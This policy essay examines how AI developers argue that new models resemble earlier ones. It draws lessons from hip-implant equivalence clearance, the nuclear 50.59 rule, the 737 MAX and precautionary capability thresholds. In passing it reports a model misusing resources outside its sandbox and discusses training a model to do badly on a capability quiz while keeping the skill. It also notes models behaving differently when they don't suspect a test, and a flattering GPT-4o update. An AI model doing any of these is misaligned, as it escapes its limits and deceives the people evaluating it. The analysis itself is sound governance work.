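AI developers could repeat each of these mistakes. The EU's code accepts models from before July 2025 as references without a full assessment, much as American law accepted hip implants from before 1976. Anthropic compared Claude Sonnet 5.5 with one model to place it below a danger threshold and with another to choose its safeguards. This is milder than the hip case because Anthropic was making two separate decisions, but a developer could easily go further and match each of a model's abilities to a different predecessor.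 A biology quiz may also predict laboratory skill no better than the wear tests predicted how the hip implants would wear.

The FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, to review the process. The institute's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) concluded that the process could not become an evaluation of safety as long as makers only had to show equivalence to an earlier device. Nobody had systematically assessed the original devices, so showing that a new one was no worse did not show that it was safe. Of the devices with new technological characteristics on which the FDA reached a decision in 2005–2007, it found 99.5% equivalent. That figure suggests a lenient test, though makers may also have avoided submitting devices they expected to fail.

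The Institute considered the available data too poor to show whether devices cleared this way were safe, though doctors' continued use of the original moderate-risk devices from before 1976 gave it at least some confidence in those. It recommended replacing the process, although it had not found a public-health crisis. Congress has kept the process, but since May 2016 the FDA has required full approval for metal-on-metal total hip replacements, and none is now on the US market.

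*Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* reports that 12.6% of devices cleared through the equivalence route were recalled within nine years, compared with 32.0% of those with full approval. Because full approval is meant for the riskiest devices, these figures are weak evidence of which review works better. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) is more informative because it compares devices within the equivalence route. Those whose predicates had already had the most serious kind of recall were 6.4 times as likely to have one themselves as matched controls (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4). Some kinds of device are harder to make safe, which could account for part of the gap.

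*Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* cites an estimate that about 4.3% of devices name a recalled device as their predicate. A rule against doing so would therefore affect few makers. An AI regulator could similarly bar developers from using a reference model once the favourable finding about it no longer holds. Under that rule, the July argument for Opus 5 would have needed a new basis after Anthropic raised its risk rating for Claude Fable 5.

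### Nuclear plants: deciding for oneself, with written criteria

American nuclear operators decide for themselves whether a change to a plant needs permission, but they can't use any standard they like. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Changes, tests, and experiments*, known as 50.59, an operator must obtain a licence amendment before making a change that meets any of eight criteria. It needs one if the change would

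- make an accident that the plant's safety analysis covers more than minimally more frequent, or its consequences more than minimally worse (two criteria);
- do the same for a malfunction of important safety equipment (two criteria);
- create the possibility of a different type of accident, or of a malfunction with a different result (two criteria);
- exceed or alter a design limit for the barriers that contain radioactive material;
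- depart from the method of evaluation used in the safety analysis.

If the operator concludes that none of these applies, it must write down why, keep the record and send the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) a summary at least every 24 months.

Southern California Edison relied on this rule when it replaced the steam generators at its San Onofre plant in 2010 and 2011. One of the new generators leaked on 31 January 2012. Dapas, Dean and Tracy (2015) explain in *Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation* that a design error had exposed the tubes to harsher conditions than expected, and more than 100 tubes wore against each other during their first cycle of operation. The estimated dose to a member of the public was 0.00005 millirem, compared with a yearly limit of 100 millirem. The harm was almost entirely financial, but it was large. The company permanently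 closed both reactors in June 2013.

Members of Congress and public interest groups wanted to know how a company could replace such major parts without permission. In *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (2014), the NRC's inspector general examined whether a licence review could have identified the problem. A former senior NRC official told the inquiry that the company should have applied for an amendment. World Nuclear News' *NRC overlooked San Onofre steam generator problem* reports that this official also said the NRC would not have approved the design. Utility Dive reports a weaker claim, that a review might have discovered the flaw.

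Dapas and colleagues, who ran the NRC offices involved, called the problems with the 50.59 process "tangential to the technical cause". They said the rule only determines when an operator must ask for a review, and that the company had a separate duty to verify the design. Both accounts may be right, since an engineering error caused the wear and a second set of engineers might have caught the error. But the former official was judging with hindsight, and the NRC's managers were reviewing their own agency.

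The inspector general's other finding is harder to dispute. San Onofre sent the NRC six updates of its safety analysis in ten years, and the NRC's staff documented reviews of only two. The staff also often reviewed operators' reports of changes well after the recommended 90 days, sometimes after a year or more. If operators judge their own changes, their written reasons are of little use unless someone reads them.

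Even so, the eight criteria are much more precise than "significantly more capable". Under a similar rule for AI, Heron's developer could probably decide on its own that Heron 2 was no more dangerous at manipulation. It would need permission for the laboratory training, because that training could create a type of accident that the earlier assessment didn't cover. Anthropic might also have needed permission to revise its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026, if a regulator treated the threshold as part of the method of evaluation.

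However, the reporting interval would have to be far shorter. At the pace of Anthropic's main releases from June to November 2026, about 14 models would come out in 24 months. The nuclear criteria may also change, because the NRC is revising its regulations wholesale under an executive order.

### The 737 MAX: presuming that the rest is unchanged

Aircraft makers rarely certify a new version of an airliner from scratch. Under the US changed product rule, the maker must in principle meet current standards, but it may keep to older ones for areas the change doesn't affect, or where meeting current ones would be impractical or add little safety. Regulators therefore largely presume that what was safe before is still safe. In March 2017, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX by amending a certificate that went back to the original 737 of 1967.

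The 737 MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically, so that the plane would handle like earlier 737s. Boeing also wanted airlines to be able to move pilots to the new plane without simulator training. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time, and when that sensor gave false readings, the software pushed the nose down repeatedly. Two planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

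The FAA then convened the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel with experts from NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. In October 2019 the panel reported that MCAS had not been evaluated as a complete, integrated function in the certification documents. During development, Boeing had increased how far a single activation could move the tail's horizontal stabiliser, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and not everyone at the FAA who needed to know had understood this. Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA had done much of the certification work. The panel recommended that regulators evaluate how every change affects the whole aircraft.

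The FAA also kept the presumption despite evidence against it. After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have more than 15 further fatal crashes over its lifetime, but the agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. A presumption of continuity is safe only if a specific event ends it and somebody has both the duty and the courage to say that the event has occurred.

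Boeing had introduced part of the danger by trying to make the plane behave like its predecessor. An AI developer has a similar temptation when a model must score no higher than its reference. The developer could train Heron 2 to do badly on the biology quiz, but the model might still have the skill the quiz tests.

The presumption is also weaker for AI models than for aircraft because nobody can reliably tell which abilities further training leaves unchanged. An engineer can point to a wing that nobody has modified, but further training can change weights throughout a model. Training GPT-4o to write insecure code, for example, also changed its answers to unrelated questions.

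### Treating a threshold as crossed

Developers can avoid some of these arguments by using a precautionary classification. If a developer cannot rule out that a model has crossed a capability threshold, the developer treats the model as though it has until somebody shows otherwise.

In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter protections, which it called ASL-3, to Claude Opus 4. It had not determined that the model had passed the threshold for them, but could no longer rule that out as it had for every earlier model. In one trial, people tried to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic released the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day without the ASL-3 protections. That July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology and chemistry, while stating that it had no definitive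 evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

These decisions were cautious but also convenient, because the developers already had the safeguards ready or nearly ready, and applying them allowed a model to be released without first settling a hard scientific question. Even a modest chance of danger justifies the filters if unnecessary ones would annoy some biologists but leaving out necessary ones could contribute to an attack.

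The approach is harder to use at the next threshold up, where the protections cost more or do not yet exist. In November 2025, Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 that "confidently ruling out these thresholds is becoming increasingly difficult". These were the thresholds for automating an entry-level researcher's job and for helping a state with a mediocre biological weapons programme match the best ones. In an expert trial, people using Opus 4.5 scored substantially higher and made fewer critical errors than people using earlier models, although their protocols would still have failed. Anthropic described its biological finding as less clear than it would like, partly because it knew little about how such programmes work.

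Anthropic nevertheless concluded that Opus 4.5 was below both thresholds. In February 2026, it repeated the admission word for word and reached the same conclusion about Opus 4.6. The biological evidence was slightly more reassuring this time, because Opus 4.6 helped experts a little less than Opus 4.5 had.

In 2025 Anthropic treated one threshold as crossed because it could not clearly rule out that a model had crossed it. It treated a higher threshold as not crossed, although it could not rule that one out as clearly as it wanted. Anthropic may well have had less doubt about the higher threshold, but it did not state how sure it had to be. A company that doesn't set that standard in advance can always call its doubt small when the safeguards are expensive.

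The evidence on automated research was also thin. Opus 4.5 scored roughly at the cutoff below which Anthropic could rule out the threshold on scores alone, so the company also asked 18 employees who used the model heavily whether it could fully replace a junior researcher, and none thought so. All 16 people surveyed about Opus 4.6 said the same of that model, but some thought it would already be close with powerful enough supporting software. In one automated test, an experimental setup more than doubled the result of Anthropic's standard one. The staff know the work better than any outsider does, but they work for the company that wants to release the model.

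Anthropic handled this threshold better than the biological one. It promised sabotage risk reports for models clearly beyond Opus 4.5, whether or not they crossed the threshold, so readers would get an analysis of the danger without the company first having to settle borderline cases. It made no matching promise for biological weapons, where it planned more research into threats, tests and safeguards.

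A precautionary rating should also be easier to remove than a finding based on observed behaviour. Nobody has shown that the model is dangerous, so the developer doesn't have to show that the model has changed. A better test that places it well below the threshold is enough. In the Heron example, by contrast, the developer has to show that Heron 2 no longer does something that people observed Heron 1 doing.

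### The case for presuming continuity

Shapiro argues in *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review* that the equivalence route is the right approach for most medical devices. About 98% of the devices that need review reach the US market this way, and about 2% through full approval or a variant of it. If the FDA abolished the route, it would have to carry out about fifty times as many full reviews, many of them for small changes to familiar products.

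AI developers have the same problem on a tighter schedule. A six-week study would take up most or all of the time between two of Anthropic's recent main releases. If every release needed such a study, the few specialists who can run one would rarely have time to study anything else, such as new kinds of attack or models from companies that test very little.

Running more tests can also make each one worse. Anthropic lengthened its testing interval in 2024 to avoid rushed work. In 2026, its staff were under time pressure and used Opus 4.6 to debug the software for evaluating Opus 4.6 itself. Anthropic didn't think this caused a significant problem with that model, but warned that hurried teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand. A retest under such conditions would have a low $q$, and the developer might do better to run fewer tests properly.

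The most serious objection to constant retesting is that it delays safety improvements. Suppose customers run one million long programming jobs a month, and 0.3% of those Heron 1 delivers contain faulty code, compared with 0.1% for Heron 2. Holding Heron 2 back for six weeks would leave customers with about 2,800 more faulty jobs. In a real case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 misused resources outside its sandbox far less often than Mythos 5, so delaying Mythos 5.2 would have left users with a more reckless model.

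These are good reasons to exempt some changes from testing, but they give little support for presuming that every successor is like its predecessor. A regulator could list in advance the changes that need no new study. The list would leave out training on laboratory data, but it could include adding a filter or restoring an earlier version. OpenAI did the latter when it withdrew its flattering update to GPT-4o, and a six-week study of a model it already knew would have been unnecessary.

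An urgent fix doesn't have to wait for the study. The Heron developer can release Heron 2 immediately with the approvals and with biology filters strict enough for a model that might have crossed the threshold. Customers can then use the better programming model while the biologists take their six weeks. This works only for dangers that safeguards can contain, and it would not work for published weights, because users could remove the safeguards.

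Experts could also test a random sample of the releases for which developers claim an exemption. Suppose that one claim in ten is wrong and that a proper study exposes half of the wrong ones. Each audit then has a 5% chance of finding a false claim, and 20 audits have a

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

chance of finding at least one. This would not make any particular model safe, but regulators would learn roughly how far they could trust the claims. Neither the FDA nor the NRC seems to have collected this kind of evidence in the cases above. The Institute of Medicine could not tell how safe cleared devices were, and the NRC's staff had left most of San Onofre's updates without a documented review.

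### What embedded evaluators can settle

In late 2026, AI companies began giving some outside evaluators internal access to check their claims. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access much like that of its own staff. Anthropic compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. It cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

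People with this kind of access can settle many of the factual questions that an exemption depends on. They could compare the build the biologists studied with the build on sale. They could also find out whether the developer tried as hard to bring out the new model's abilities as the old one's, or ask the training team what was in the laboratory data. For example, when METR read the private version of Anthropic's August risk report, it found an estimate much closer to a doubling than readers could tell from the published text.

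Access also makes it harder for a developer to present evidence selectively. An evaluator who can search internal records may find a test that the company ran but left out, or an employee who disagreed with the conclusion. This helps most where the burden of proof is on the developer, because the regulator otherwise sees only the evidence the developer submits.

But embedded evaluators can't observe failures that no test has produced, and they are as uncertain as the developer about how a model will behave when it doesn't suspect a test. Access also doesn't make evaluators such as METR the right people to decide how much risk the public should accept. They can improve the estimates of $p$ and $q$ in the decision rule, but $L$ depends partly on how people value lives and on whose losses count.

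Their findings can also be hard for others to check, as with the redacted evidence in METR's study of Anthropic's pace of progress. That study took eleven weeks, and six people cannot examine every exemption in such depth. They would do better to concentrate on exemptions where a mistake would affect several later models.

The comparison with bank examiners is also limited because they work for regulators that can order a bank to change its practices. METR can publish its disagreement, which may embarrass a company into running another test, but the company can still release the model. If a law gave the developer the burden of proof and named an authority to judge whether it had met that burden, an embedded evaluator's report could determine whether the biologists had to return.
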